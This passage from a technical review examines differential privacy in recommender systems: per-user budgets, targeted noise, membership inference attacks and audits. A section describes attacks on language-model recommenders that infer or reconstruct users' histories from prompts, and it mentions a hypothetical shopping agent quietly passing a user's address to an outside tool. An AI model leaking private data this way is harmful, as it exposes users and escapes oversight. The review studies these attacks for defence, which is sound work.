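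Federated updates partly avoid this problem. Each number in an update already reflects the user's whole history, so it remains useful after the shuffler separates it from the others. Minto and colleagues use a proxy that removes identifying details such as internet addresses, splits each user's message into single reports, and mixes them with other people's. They cite a proof that shuffling can greatly strengthen the guarantee, but don't calculate the improvement for their own system. The improvement may be modest, because the reports in each round are spread over about 49,000 numbers. Each report can be confused with only about 150 others about the same number, rather than with reports from all 75,040 users.

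Removing names doesn't stop privacy budgets from adding up. Minto and colleagues criticise an earlier federated design for assuming that it does. The company may be unable to tell which 2,000 reports came from Ben's phone, but all of them still depend on his history. The extra protection also requires the shuffler to keep each report's origin secret. If the company runs the shuffler or obtains its logs, users are protected only by the noise their devices added, which in this system means a total ε of 5,000.

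## Protecting only some users or some interactions

Adding noise for everyone lowers accuracy even where nobody asked for protection, so several researchers have tried adding it only for certain people or items. Some of these schemes keep a privacy guarantee for the people who get the noise. Others lose the guarantee because true ratings still reach the output or because the choice of what to protect depends on the private data.

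### A separate budget for each user

Personalised differential privacy gives each user i a separate budget, εᵢ. Liu and colleagues, who draw their user and item vectors at random, replace ε with εᵢ in the ordinary definition and compare two datasets that differ only in whether they include user i's record.

The server controls εᵢ by giving the user's ratings a weight wᵢ when it adds up the prediction errors. In the Netflix experiment a squared error can be at most 25, so a user with mᵢ ratings adds at most Bᵢ = 25mᵢwᵢ to the total. If B is the most that anyone may add and ε is the system's overall budget, then

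εᵢ = ε × Bᵢ / 2B.

With ε = 250 and B = 2,500, as in that experiment, someone with 100 fully weighted ratings has a personal budget of 125. This is half of 250 because the definition is based on removing a record rather than replacing it. Someone with ten ratings has a budget of 12.5. To lower the first person's budget to 1, the server would have to weight their ratings at 0.008, and the model would learn almost nothing from them. A user whose ratings have a weight of zero is left out of the training data but can still get good recommendations from the published item vectors.

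Ben's guarantee holds whatever weights other people choose. The model loses information from cautious users, and if many people with unusual tastes ask for small privacy budgets, it will have little information about the items they like.

Budgets can also vary within one history. *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec, 2015) shrinks the more private entries before the computation, so the same Laplace noise hides them better. If a service counts Ben as a tenth of a listener for one album, his play of that album has a tenth of the usual ε. The budgets still add up, so 100 plays at ε = 0.1 and ten at ε = 1 have a combined limit of ε = 20.

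A user's choice of budget may be revealing. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) points out that the few existing papers on varying budgets assume that people's demand for privacy is independent of their data. Suppose Ben would choose ε = 0.1 if his history contained something embarrassing and ε = 5 if it didn't. Switching between the two cases means removing one record and adding the other, so the output can change an observer's odds between them by a factor of up to e^5.1, or about 164. If he chose 0.1 in both cases, the largest factor would be e^0.2, or about 1.22.

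### A few users who share everything

In *Controlling privacy in recommender systems*, Xin and Jaakkola (2014) divide users into a small public group, who share all their ratings, and a large private group, who share none. The server learns the item vectors from the public group alone and sends them to everyone. Each private user's device then combines these vectors with the user's own ratings to compute recommendations locally, as in the billboard model.

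The published vectors would be the same whatever the private users had rated, so these users have an ε of zero, the strongest possible guarantee, even against the company. Public users have no protection. The guarantee covers only ratings, and Xin and Jaakkola leave out what a private user later reveals by choosing a recommended film.

Xin and Jaakkola tested the idea on MovieLens 10M, making the users with the most ratings public first. With 1% of users public, about 700 people, the RMSE was 0.876 stars, which they describe as close to the best possible. But Berlioz and colleagues reached 0.874 on the same dataset using only film and user averages. The two tests divided the data differently, and Xin and Jaakkola's test set has ten ratings from every user, which gives more weight to people with short histories. Even so, their result doesn't clearly show that 700 public users are enough to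 learn people's individual tastes.

For the same total number of ratings, a public group of randomly chosen users worked better than one made up of the most active users, because the random group contained more people. The theory assumes that the public users are a random sample, but volunteers may not be. A user whose tastes no volunteer shares will get poor recommendations.

To improve the vectors, Xin and Jaakkola also ask private users for limited information. In one version, the device predicts the user's missing ratings and marks each film as above (+) or below (−) its average. It then sends either this list or its opposite, with equal probability, multiplied by a number representing the typical size of the deviations. If Ben's list for three films is (+, +, −), the server receives either that or (−, −, +). A plus for a single film therefore reveals nothing about whether he likes it,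 but the server learns for certain that he puts the first two films on the same side of the average and the third on the other.

This is not differential privacy for any finite ε, because Ben's device could never send (+, −, +). The protection also fails once the server learns one of the answers. If Ben writes online that he loves the first film, the server can work out the rest of his list, though it can't tell directly which entries are real ratings and which are predictions.

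In the tests, this method was more accurate than adding Laplace noise to the ratings at ε = 5. Xin and Jaakkola call the guarantee at that setting very weak, and it covers only one rating in a list of 10,677. But their own method has no finite ε, so the comparison doesn't show a better trade-off between accuracy and differential privacy. The tests also had only 100 public users and up to 400 private ones. In their reply to reviewers, posted on NeurIPS's page for *Controlling privacy in recommender systems*, they explain that filling in complete lists for more people was too expensive. They also argue that differential privacy does not apply directly when users distrust the server, though they acknowledge that local differential privacy does.

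### Reusing the same neighbours

In *ReuseKNN*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2022) decide who needs noise by counting how often the system uses each person's ratings. Their recommender predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings of the ten most suitable users who have rated it. Once it has used someone's ratings more than a set number of times, about 93 for MovieLens 1M, it adds noise to them in later predictions. Everyone else's ratings stay exact.

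An ordinary neighbourhood recommender uses many people as neighbours, and most of them exceed the threshold. ReuseKNN relies on fewer people by ranking candidates on both similarity and reusability. One measure of reusability, called Gain, is the share of Ana's rated films that the candidate has also rated. Another, called Expect, favours candidates who have rated many popular films, regardless of who receives the recommendation.

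The table compares ordinary neighbours with neighbours chosen by Gain. Errors are mean absolute errors, measured in stars for every dataset except Last.fm, where scores run from 1 to 1,000.

| Dataset | Users over the threshold, ordinary | Users over the threshold, Gain | Error, ordinary, no noise | Error, ordinary, noise for all | Error, ordinary, noise over the threshold | Error, Gain, noise over the threshold |
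|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 80% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Douban (films) | 97% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Last.fm | 99.9% | 80% | 47 | 128 | 119 | 115 |
| Ciao (films) | 8% | 8% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Goodreads (books) | 65% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Far fewer people need noise on most of the datasets, but the gain in accuracy is small. Except on Last.fm, noise for everyone adds less than a tenth of a star to the error, so limiting it to fewer people can't reduce the error much. Some of the improvement must come from choosing better neighbours, since on MovieLens the noisy version of Gain is more accurate than ordinary neighbours without noise. Testing Gain with noise for everyone would separate the effect of better neighbours from the effect of less noise, but Müllner and colleagues don't report such a test.

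People below the threshold have no differential privacy, because the system predicts from their exact ratings. An attacker using fake accounts like those Calandrino and colleagues described might be able to isolate one such person and learn up to 93 true ratings, more than half of the average MovieLens 1M history. In a live service the number of uses keeps growing, so more people would reach the threshold over time, each having already contributed 93 exact ratings.

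The guarantee for people above the threshold is also weaker than the stated one. Two coin tosses decide whether to keep the true rating, which happens three times out of four, or replace it with a random one. Müllner and colleagues divide 0.75 by 0.25 to get ε = ln 3, or 1.1. But the random rating can be any of the five possible values, including the true one, so the system outputs the true value 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The ratio is therefore 16, which makes ε for a single noisy rating ln 16, or 2.8.

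For a person whose ratings are partly exact and partly noisy, they give the formula

ε = ln(3 + 4 × exact uses / noisy uses).

Someone with 93 exact uses and 372 noisy ones would have an ε of 1.39. After 1,000 more noisy uses, the formula gives 1.19, so privacy appears to improve as the system releases more information about the person. Müllner and colleagues conclude that reuse gives these people better privacy. But the extra releases can't undo the 93 exact ones, and under composition they can only add to the privacy loss. The formula describes how likely a randomly chosen use is to be genuine, which is not what differential privacy limits.

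ReuseKNN does reduce exposure. On MovieLens 1M, the average number of exact uses per person falls from 331 with ordinary neighbours and no noise to 35 with Gain and 31 with Expect. This reduction is useful, but it does not protect against an attacker who needs only a few ratings.

### Noise on the most stereotypical items

Targeted differential privacy puts noise on part of every user's history. In their 2026 paper, Müllner and colleagues choose the items that say most about a sensitive trait such as gender. They take the score from Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*. For a man, an item's score is

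(share of men who rated it − share of women who rated it) / the larger of the two shares.

If 40% of men and 10% of women have rated a film, it scores 0.75 for a man and −0.75 for a woman. The score does not account for how many people have rated the film. MovieLens 1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so a film that only one man and one woman have rated scores 0.61 for women.

The system ranks the items in each user's history by how stereotypical they are and adds noise to the highest-ranked ones. A setting called β is the share of the history left unchanged, so at β = 0.3 the system adds noise to the most stereotypical 70%. The noise is the random replacement of ratings described earlier, whose true ε is larger than the stated one.

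The experiments use MovieLens 1M, which has about 166 ratings per user, and Bookcrossing, a collection of book ratings that has 3,971 users after filtering, with about 16 ratings each. The sensitive trait is gender in MovieLens and being younger than 32 in Bookcrossing, where 41% of users are. The attacker is a small neural network that is given users' ratings after noise is added. It is trained on users whose trait is known and predicts the trait for others. Müllner and colleagues measure its balanced accuracy, which for gender is the average of the share of men and the share of women it classifies correctly, so always answering "man" would score 0.5.

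The experiments used two recommenders. One uses meta-learning, in which an additional network generates separate model parameters for each user. The table gives the meta-learning recommender's mean absolute error when the noise covers every rating (β = 0).

| Stated ε | Ratings replaced | Error, MovieLens 1M | Attack on gender | Error, Bookcrossing | Attack on age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
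| No noise | 0% | 0.686 | 0.743 | 1.179 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.699 | 0.744 | 1.182 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.703 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.905 | 0.640 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.757 | 0.718 | 1.504 | 0.642 |

Adding noise to everything is a poor defence against this attack. At ε = 0.1, the attacker on MovieLens keeps about 90% of its advantage over guessing. Meta-learning lowers the error at every setting, but on MovieLens the noise still raises the error by nearly the same proportion, 10% with meta-learning and 11% without it at ε = 0.1.

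With targeted noise at ε = 0.1, the attack was least successful on both datasets at β = 0.3, where it was less successful than with noise on everything. Adding noise to a random 70% of each history didn't have this effect, although it reduced accuracy about as much.

Müllner and colleagues attribute this to the mix of items in each history. About 60% of the average user's items lean towards the user's own group, so adding noise to the top 70% covers all of them. The random replacements lean either way about equally often, so the average score of a MovieLens history falls from 0.13 to 0.04, close to neutral. Adding noise to the remaining 30% would replace items that lean the other way and raise the average again.

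This explanation fits the results, but it also means that targeted noise hides gender better because it changes how common each film is among men and women, not because of a smaller ε or wider coverage. It leaves more of the true ratings in place than noise on everything does. If only men's histories get noise, the film that 40% of men and 10% of women have rated remains in about 21% of men's histories and 10% of women's, so it is much less useful to the attacker.

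Escobedo and colleagues found that choosing items by gender can also make a user's gender easier to infer. They changed up to 10% of the history of users whose tastes were typical of their gender. Removing stereotypical films reduced their attacker's balanced accuracy on MovieLens 1M from 0.618 to 0.566 and made recommendations slightly less accurate. Adding films typical of the other gender raised the attacker's balanced accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.88. Perhaps the added films came from such a small group that they revealed the user's true gender. Before any changes, their attacker scored 0.618 and the later one scored 0.743 on nearly the same data, so the strength of the attacker matters at least as much as most of the defences in the table.

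### What happens to the guarantee

Targeted noise has no finite ε, even for a single rating, because the history itself determines which ratings get noise. Suppose Ben has ten ratings, the seven most stereotypical get noise, and *Alien* ranks seventh. At a stated ε of 0.1, *Alien* disappears from his noisy history 48% of the time. If one of his three unprotected ratings had instead been for a film more stereotypical than *Alien*, *Alien* would rank eighth, get no noise and always appear. An observer who sees a noisy history without *Alien* can therefore rule out the second history with certainty.

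A service could avoid this problem by publishing a fixed list of sensitive items and applying randomised response to every user's entries for those items, whether or not the user has rated them. Those entries would then keep their guarantee. The 2023 review by Müllner and colleagues describes another option, which is to add some noise to every rating and more to the sensitive ones. The test of that scheme divided the ratings into sensitive and non-sensitive at random, so it couldn't show what a choice based on the data would reveal. The review also describes a system that adds noise only to the non-zero entries of a training update, which loses the guarantee much as EANA does.

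The unchanged ratings are a more practical weakness. For an average MovieLens history, β = 0.3 leaves about 50 ratings unchanged, many more than Narayanan and Shmatikov needed to single out most Netflix subscribers. An attacker who finds Ben's record this way also sees any of his protected ratings that the noise did not change. The item Ben most wants to hide may also be one that doesn't reveal gender. An album for people recovering from alcoholism could be equally popular with men and women, and the scheme would then probably leave it unprotected.

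Calculating the scores also requires data on people's genders. Müllner and colleagues list this as a limitation because collecting that data may create a new privacy risk. The problem would be smaller if volunteers supplied the data for the scores and each user's device selected the items to protect. The researchers also caution that a different attacker might give different results, and that they tested only matrix factorisation.

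### Did noise improve the book recommendations?

Surprisingly, the error on Bookcrossing in the table is 37% lower at ε = 2 than without any noise. Müllner and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Such overfitting is a real risk with only 16 ratings per user.

A regularising effect doesn't fit this pattern well, because it would more likely appear gradually. Replacing 5% of the ratings made no difference, but replacing 12% cut the error by more than a third. The recommender without meta-learning shows the same sudden drop in error, from 1.378 at ε = 3 to 0.827 at ε = 2. That makes bad luck in training one model an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a cause that both models share.

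One such cause could be the tuning, because Müllner and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each ε and for the data without noise, so the rows of the table differ in more than the noise. If the search missed good settings for the noise-free data and for ε = 3, the errors in those rows would be too high. Even if noise did act as a regulariser, a well-tuned model without noise should have got most of the same benefit from its ordinary penalties. A mistake in preparing or scoring the data is also possible, since Bookcrossing ratings run from 1 to 10 and an average error of 0.74 is surprisingly small for users with so few ratings.

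Training the noise-free model with the settings chosen for ε = 2 would be a simple check. If its error fell to about 0.74, the original baseline was poorly tuned, and noise increases error by much more than the published percentages. The error of 1.504 at ε = 0.1 is 28% above the published baseline but would be about twice the retuned one.

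## Whether the noise weakens attacks in practice

A privacy budget limits what any attacker can learn, including attackers with methods nobody has invented yet. An experiment shows only how one attacker did against one system, so a better attack might work even if that one failed. If the attack succeeds, the system leaks at least as much as the attacker recovered.

Researchers usually test with membership inference, because they can compare its success rate directly with ε. The attacker tries to tell whether the training data included a given record, which can be Ben's whole history or a single play.

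### The highest success rate that ε allows

Suppose an attacker studies a system's output and decides whether Ben's data were in the training set. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say yes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a yes when Ben's data are there, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a yes when they are not, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Since D and D′ are neighbours, the definition of differential privacy gives

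TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the outputs that lead to a no gives another limit, which for δ = 0 is

TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR).

The table shows whichever limit is lower. Its last column gives the highest possible AUC, e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The AUC measures how well the attacker's scores separate members of the training data from non-members.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest AUC |
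|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.953 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% | 0.993 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 1 |

A low FPR matters because most of the people an attacker might test aren't in the data. If 1,000 of a million people are members, an attack with an FPR of 1% wrongly picks out 9,990 people. Even if it also finds every member, only 9% of the people it picks out are members.

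### Attacks on whole histories

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tested an attacker who knows what a person has played or bought and can see what the service recommends to them. The attacker uses separate ratings data to compute a vector for each item, then subtracts the average vector of the recommended items from that of the person's past items. A small difference suggests that the service has learned the person's taste. The attacker builds a "shadow" recommender with known members and trains a small neural network on its users to find out how small the difference has to be.

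The tests used Amazon music ratings, Last.fm and MovieLens 1M, with three types of recommender. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.775 to 0.998 when the attacker had similar data and knew which type of recommender the service used. It ranged from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.98 when the attacker guessed the wrong type.

A guarantee with ε below 6.2 would rule out an AUC of 0.998 if it covered both the person's whole history and their own recommendations. Joint differential privacy leaves out the person's own recommendations, which are what this attacker looks at. Adding noise to the item vectors wouldn't necessarily stop the attack, since Ben's phone would still combine the noisy vectors with his true history. The noise might help only by making his recommendations less personal.

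The experiment also made membership easy to detect. Members received personal recommendations, while all non-members received the most popular items, so the attacker could succeed by noticing whether a list was personal. Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence changes only what non-members see, giving them a random tenth of a larger set of popular items. On the Amazon data, this cut the AUC from 0.987 to 0.576 for neural collaborative filtering, but only to 0.812 for an item-based recommender. The defence has no ε, so it gives no differential privacy guarantee.

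*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a simpler attack that needs no shadow recommender. It checks whether someone's recommendations are closer to their own history or to generally popular items. Randomising the popular items would probably hinder this attack less. To measure what training itself reveals, a researcher would have to give Ben personal recommendations from two models, one trained with his history and one without it, and see whether an attacker could tell them apart.

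### Attacks on single interactions

In *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied a server that follows the rules of federated training but tries to infer which items its users chose. Each device trains on the user's real items and on four times as many decoys, which are random items the user hasn't chosen. The device's update shows which item vectors changed, but the server has to work out which fifth belong to real items.

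The server starts by labelling a random fifth of the items as real and training its own copy of the model on those labels. If a label is right, the item's vector in the copy tends to be close to the one the device sent. The server keeps the labels of the closest items, assigns new random labels to the rest, and repeats.

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens 100K, on purchase and play data from the games service Steam, and on Amazon data for mobile phone products. Random guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.20. The attack scored 0.59 to 0.67 against neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and 0.39 to 0.60 against LightGCN, which builds its vectors from the links between users and items. Most of these scores improved when the attacker knew which items were popular.

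The table shows results on the Steam data when devices added Gaussian noise to their updates. The noise scale is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and the hit rate is the share of users whose hidden game appeared in their top ten.

| Noise scale | NCF: attack F1 | NCF: hit rate | LightGCN: attack F1 | LightGCN: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
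| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise stops the attack only by badly damaging the recommendations, which is true for NCF but not for LightGCN. With LightGCN, a noise scale of 0.01 removed about two-thirds of the attacker's advantage over guessing and barely reduced accuracy.

They call this local differential privacy, but they don't state an ε or limit the size of an update. Without such a limit, noise of a fixed size can't guarantee any finite ε.

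The attack allows a rough estimate of the actual leakage. The server picks about as many items as there are real ones, so an F1 of 0.67 means it finds about 67% of the real items, and its wrong picks amount to 8% of the decoys. Leaving aside anything the server could have guessed without the update, these rates imply an ε of at least ln(0.67/0.08), or about 2.1, for each interaction. At a noise scale of 0.01, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.7, though a better attack might raise it.

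Instead of adding noise, Yuan and colleagues penalise changes to the shared item vectors during training, so that the model stores more of what it learns in the user's vector, which stays on the device. With NCF on MovieLens, the penalty left the attack no better than guessing and did not make the recommendations worse, but on the Amazon data the attack's F1 score never fell below 0.31. The penalty provides no privacy guarantee, and a server that knew about it could train its own copies of the model with the same penalty.

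*RecPS* shows how much the choice of attack matters. In its attack, a tester trains about 500 versions of a recommender, each on a random half of the interactions, then checks whether the model being tested is more confident about each interaction than it usually is about interactions outside its training data. The attack had an AUC above 0.9 for every dataset and model, and about 0.99 on Amazon music and beauty products. None of the models used differential privacy.

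When δ is zero, ln(TPR/FPR) can't exceed ε, so *RecPS* uses this quantity to score each interaction. Users' average scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97. An earlier attack had a reported TPR of about 15% at an FPR of 5%, which gives a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. An auditor using only the earlier attack might have thought that models trained without noise leaked little more than ε = 1 allows.

*RecPS* averages the scores to avoid overstating the risk for active users. But the average isn't an upper limit on what an attacker can learn about a whole history, and it can hide one very exposed interaction.

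### Histories in a language model's prompt

A recommender built on a language model may receive people's histories in its prompt, the text that accompanies each request. Private training limits what the model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't protect histories in the prompt.

*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that contain one to ten examples, each consisting of another user's history and the items recommended to that user. If Ben's history is an example in Ana's prompt, her recommendations may depend on it directly. Joint differential privacy is meant to limit that kind of influence.

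The attacker knows Ben's history and some of his past recommendations, and submits the history as an ordinary request. If most of the ten new recommendations match the old ones, his example was probably in the prompt. Another version of the attack replaces a few items in the history with very different ones. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably copying them from his example.

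Both attacks worked well on film, book and beauty-product data, and newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. Asking the model whether it had seen the history also worked, until He and colleagues added an instruction not to answer that question. Telling the model to vary its recommendations, or having another agent check them for copying, weakened the two main attacks in some cases but left them effective overall. He and colleagues suggest differentially private prompts as a more principled defence, but they did not test them and expect them to reduce accuracy.

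Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, tried to reconstruct the prompt itself. Their attacker intercepts the model's logits, the numbers that determine how likely each possible next word is. A second language model, trained on 1.5 million made-up prompts about films or books, turns the logits back into the prompt's text. The table shows the results for two recommenders. One of them, CoLLM, also uses vectors from ordinary collaborative filtering, which seem to interfere with the attack.

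| Recommender and data | Titles recovered | Age and gender both correct |
|---|---|---|
| TALLRec, films | 65% | 87% |
| TALLRec, books | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM, films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM, books | 26% | 28% |

Someone who sees only the finished recommendations can't use this attack, and longer prompts are harder to reconstruct. But making the recommender less accurate did little to stop it. When Wang and colleagues lowered TALLRec's AUC on films from 0.66 to 0.59 by adding bad training data, the attacker still recovered 63% of the titles.

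Stored memory creates a similar problem. *MRMMIA* (2026) presents a membership attack on chat agents' memory, which may hold records that were never in any training set. Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of an assistant that looks up someone's medical information to recommend a restaurant. A small ε for the underlying model wouldn't limit what the assistant does with that information.

### When the budget is large and the attack still fails

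At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to be almost certain, but known attacks may still do poorly. Parsarad and Wagner cite findings that DP-SGD protects better than several newer defences even at high ε. *Fast-adapting and Privacy-preserving Federated Recommender System* (2021) reports that differentially private noise made a membership attack less accurate, and that the attack did better as ε increased.

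One reason is that ε describes the worst case. For the listener with 116 artists, ε for the whole history was 11.6 whether the service published a noisy count for each artist or a single noisy total. An ε of 11.6 allows an attacker to find almost every such member at an FPR of 1%. By a normal approximation, the best possible attacker, who knows everyone else's data, reaches a TPR of 99.98% with the single total but only about 10% with the separate counts.

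Real attackers also tend to know less than the guarantee assumes. It covers an attacker who sees every training step and knows all the other records, while a stranger might see only a few of Ben's recommendations. If the noise needed for ε = 1 would make a service's recommendations too inaccurate, training with ε = 10 may therefore be much better than training with no noise.

The attacks in these tests may have been too weak to justify relying on large privacy budgets. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution*, point out that existing attacks on single interactions work poorly on rarely chosen items, because there is little information about them. A test that uses such an attack could miss leaks about the items that reveal most about a person.

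Many tests also assume a passive attacker. In *RAIFLE*, the server instead manipulates the features of the items it shows, which makes users' interactions easier to reconstruct. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023), which covers federated learning in general, finds that adding enough noise to stop its active attack would significantly damage the model.

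An attack's average performance can hide how well it works on the people at greatest risk. Suppose an attack always recognises the most unusual 1% of members and does no better than chance on everyone else. Its AUC would be 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But at an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR would be about 1.1%, eleven times the rate expected by chance, and nearly all the members it identified would be the unusual ones.

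Which users are most exposed depends on what the attacker sees. When the attacker sees the noisy artist counts, the best attacker's TPR rises from 10% for someone with 116 artists to about 78% for someone with 1,000. But in the MovieLens test by Yuan and colleagues, users with fewer interactions were easier to attack.

Large privacy budgets probably do protect typical users from unsophisticated attackers, but there is too little evidence from recommenders to say the same of users with rare tastes. The strongest attack described here, from *RecPS*, was tested only on models without differential privacy. A direct test would run it on recommenders trained at several values of ε and report the results for the most exposed users separately.

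### How to audit a privacy claim

An auditor's attack has to match the company's privacy claim. If a company claims a user-level ε of 5 against anyone who sees its published item vectors, the auditor should attack those vectors and try to detect whole user histories. Trying to detect single plays would be a less demanding test, and attacking a user's own recommendations would test a protection the company never promised.

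The auditor would then train the system many times, with and without certain histories, including very short ones, very long ones and some with rare items. Invented histories are useful because no model can have seen them. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) warns that language models may already have memorised MovieLens 1M, which would make it hard to tell what a model learned during the audit. He and colleagues checked their models for such memorisation and found little sign of it, since the models could complete at most 0.22% of MovieLens histories.

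The auditor should use the strongest available attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works. The auditor should report the TPR at a low FPR for each kind of history, along with the statistical uncertainty, which can be large. Suppose the auditor trains 250 models with Ben's history and 250 without it, and the attack classifies all 500 correctly. An attack with a true error rate of almost 1.5% could still make no mistakes in 250 trials, so at 95% confidence this result shows only that ε is at least 4.2. It couldn't disprove a claimed ε of 5.

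The same problem affects the scores in *RecPS*. The tester has about 250 models trained without a given interaction, so the lowest false positive rate above zero that it can measure is about 1 in 250. A high score for one interaction may depend on a single false positive, and choosing the best threshold for each interaction raises the scores further.

If the measured minimum is reliably above the claimed ε, the proof or the software must contain a mistake. If it is below, the test hasn't contradicted the claim, but the auditor can't replace the proven ε with the smaller measured value.

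For a personalised service, Salha-Galvan and Xu recommend extending the audit beyond the model. They would test long series of interactions, because several harmless answers may together reveal a secret, and check what data the system's components pass to one another. A shopping agent might send a user's home address to an outside tool without showing it in an answer, so an auditor who checked only the answers would miss it.

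## How much accuracy is lost, and who loses it

Published estimates of how much accuracy a recommender loses to differential privacy range from a few per cent to more than half. The estimates vary partly because some ways of adding noise reduce accuracy more than others, and partly because researchers set up their tests differently. The loss also varies widely between users, which the averages don't show.

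### Two broad comparisons

Müllner and colleagues' 2024 study, the source of the Last.fm figures used earlier, tested randomised response on three recommenders: LightGCN; ENMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation; and MultVAE, a variational autoencoder. MultVAE compresses a user's history into a short list of numbers, then uses them to reconstruct a score for every item.

The researchers trained each model on 60% of every user's history, used 20% to choose the training settings, and measured how much of the last 20% appeared in the user's top ten recommendations. They chose the settings on noise-free data, then added noise to the training data and retrained each model with five random seeds. The table shows the results at ε = 0.1 for whichever model changed least. The sampling shortcut described earlier makes the real protection weaker than the stated ε.

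| Data | Average history | Smallest fall in recall | Smallest rise in the popularity of recommended items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 95 films | 37% | 20% |
| Last.fm | 116 artists | 48% | 47% |
| Amazon groceries | 22 products | 57% | 133% |

At larger budgets the results were more mixed. Recall on the grocery data had already fallen at ε = 5, but on MovieLens it rose slightly for ENMF and MultVAE and began to fall only below ε = 3.

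Even at ε = 5, at least 97% of users received a list that differed from their noise-free list by one or more items. That figure means little by itself, because retraining a model with a new random seed also changes some recommendations, and Müllner and colleagues don't report how much the lists from two noise-free runs differ. The amount of overlap, which they measure by Jaccard distance, is more informative. Two lists of ten at a distance of 0.5 still share six or seven items, so an average distance above 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that noise replaced more than half of the list, although they interpret it that way. At ε = 0.1, the average distance was between 0.81 and 0.97, which corresponds to sharing three items at most, so noise replaced most of the list.

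The recall figures may overstate the loss. The published formula averages each user's percentage change in recall, so it is undefined for anyone whose original list contained no hits. Without noise, one model had a recall of 0.084 on the grocery data. With four or five hidden products per user, that is about 0.4 hits per list, so most users must have had none. If the researchers left these users out, any hits those users gained after noise was added weren't counted.

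In 2025, Parsarad and Wagner compared DP-SGD with local noise on four recommenders: neural collaborative filtering (NCF), a variational autoencoder, and two forms of matrix factorisation, SVD and BPR. They trained SVD to predict ratings, whereas BPR learns to rank items a user has chosen above items the user hasn't. They used MovieLens 1M and Yelp reviews of Arizona businesses. Their ε covers one interaction.

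With DP-SGD, NCF lost the least accuracy, under 10% at an ε of about 1. Its NDCG on MovieLens was still about 0.6 at ε = 0.1. The autoencoder was the most sensitive to noise. Local noise gave better rankings than DP-SGD for SVD on both datasets, for BPR on Yelp and for the autoencoder on MovieLens. Results with local noise also varied much less with ε.

That stability may come from the procedure. If Parsarad and Wagner only removed true items, as their description suggests, about half of every history would remain even at the smallest ε, and the model would train on a smaller dataset with no false items.

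NCF may also have done better under DP-SGD partly because it trained for less time. On MovieLens, private NCF stopped improving after about 18 passes through the data, while private SVD and BPR ran for the maximum of 400. The noise needed for a given ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If a pass had the same number of steps in each model, SVD and BPR would have needed nearly five times as much noise as NCF for the same ε. Training SVD and BPR for fewer passes might have narrowed the gap.

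### The "most popular" list as a floor

A service can always show everyone the same list of popular items while maintaining strong privacy. Suppose it counts at most 50 films per user and adds Gaussian noise for a user-level ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁶. Each count is then typically off by about 38 viewers. Even in a dataset as small as MovieLens 1M, the most popular films would probably have many hundreds of counted viewers, so the top of the list would hardly change.

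A list of the most popular items is the natural baseline for judging a private recommender. Suppose recall is 0.20 without privacy, 0.16 with privacy and 0.15 for the most popular items. The private model keeps 80% of the non-private recall but only a fifth of the gain from personalisation, since (0.16 − 0.15)/(0.20 − 0.15) = 0.2. If its recall fell to 0.15, it would still keep 75% of the non-private recall but none of that gain.

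Neither of the two broad comparisons reports the recall from recommending the most popular items to everyone. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell whether the recall that remained at ε = 0.1 in the 2024 study came from users' individual tastes or from the items' popularity.

NCF lost less than 10% of its NDCG under DP-SGD, but it may have lost much more personalisation. It recommended a much smaller part of the catalogue than it did without DP-SGD, and on Yelp the mix of business types it recommended matched users' histories poorly. Parsarad and Wagner think NCF probably achieves its high NDCG by heavily favouring popular items.

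In their advertising experiments, Laro and colleagues compared their private algorithm with both non-personalised recommendations and personalised ones that weren't private. For predicted ratings, the equivalent non-personalised baseline is each film's average rating. Private alternating least squares was barely more accurate than this baseline at a user-level ε of 1.

### Why reported losses are hard to compare

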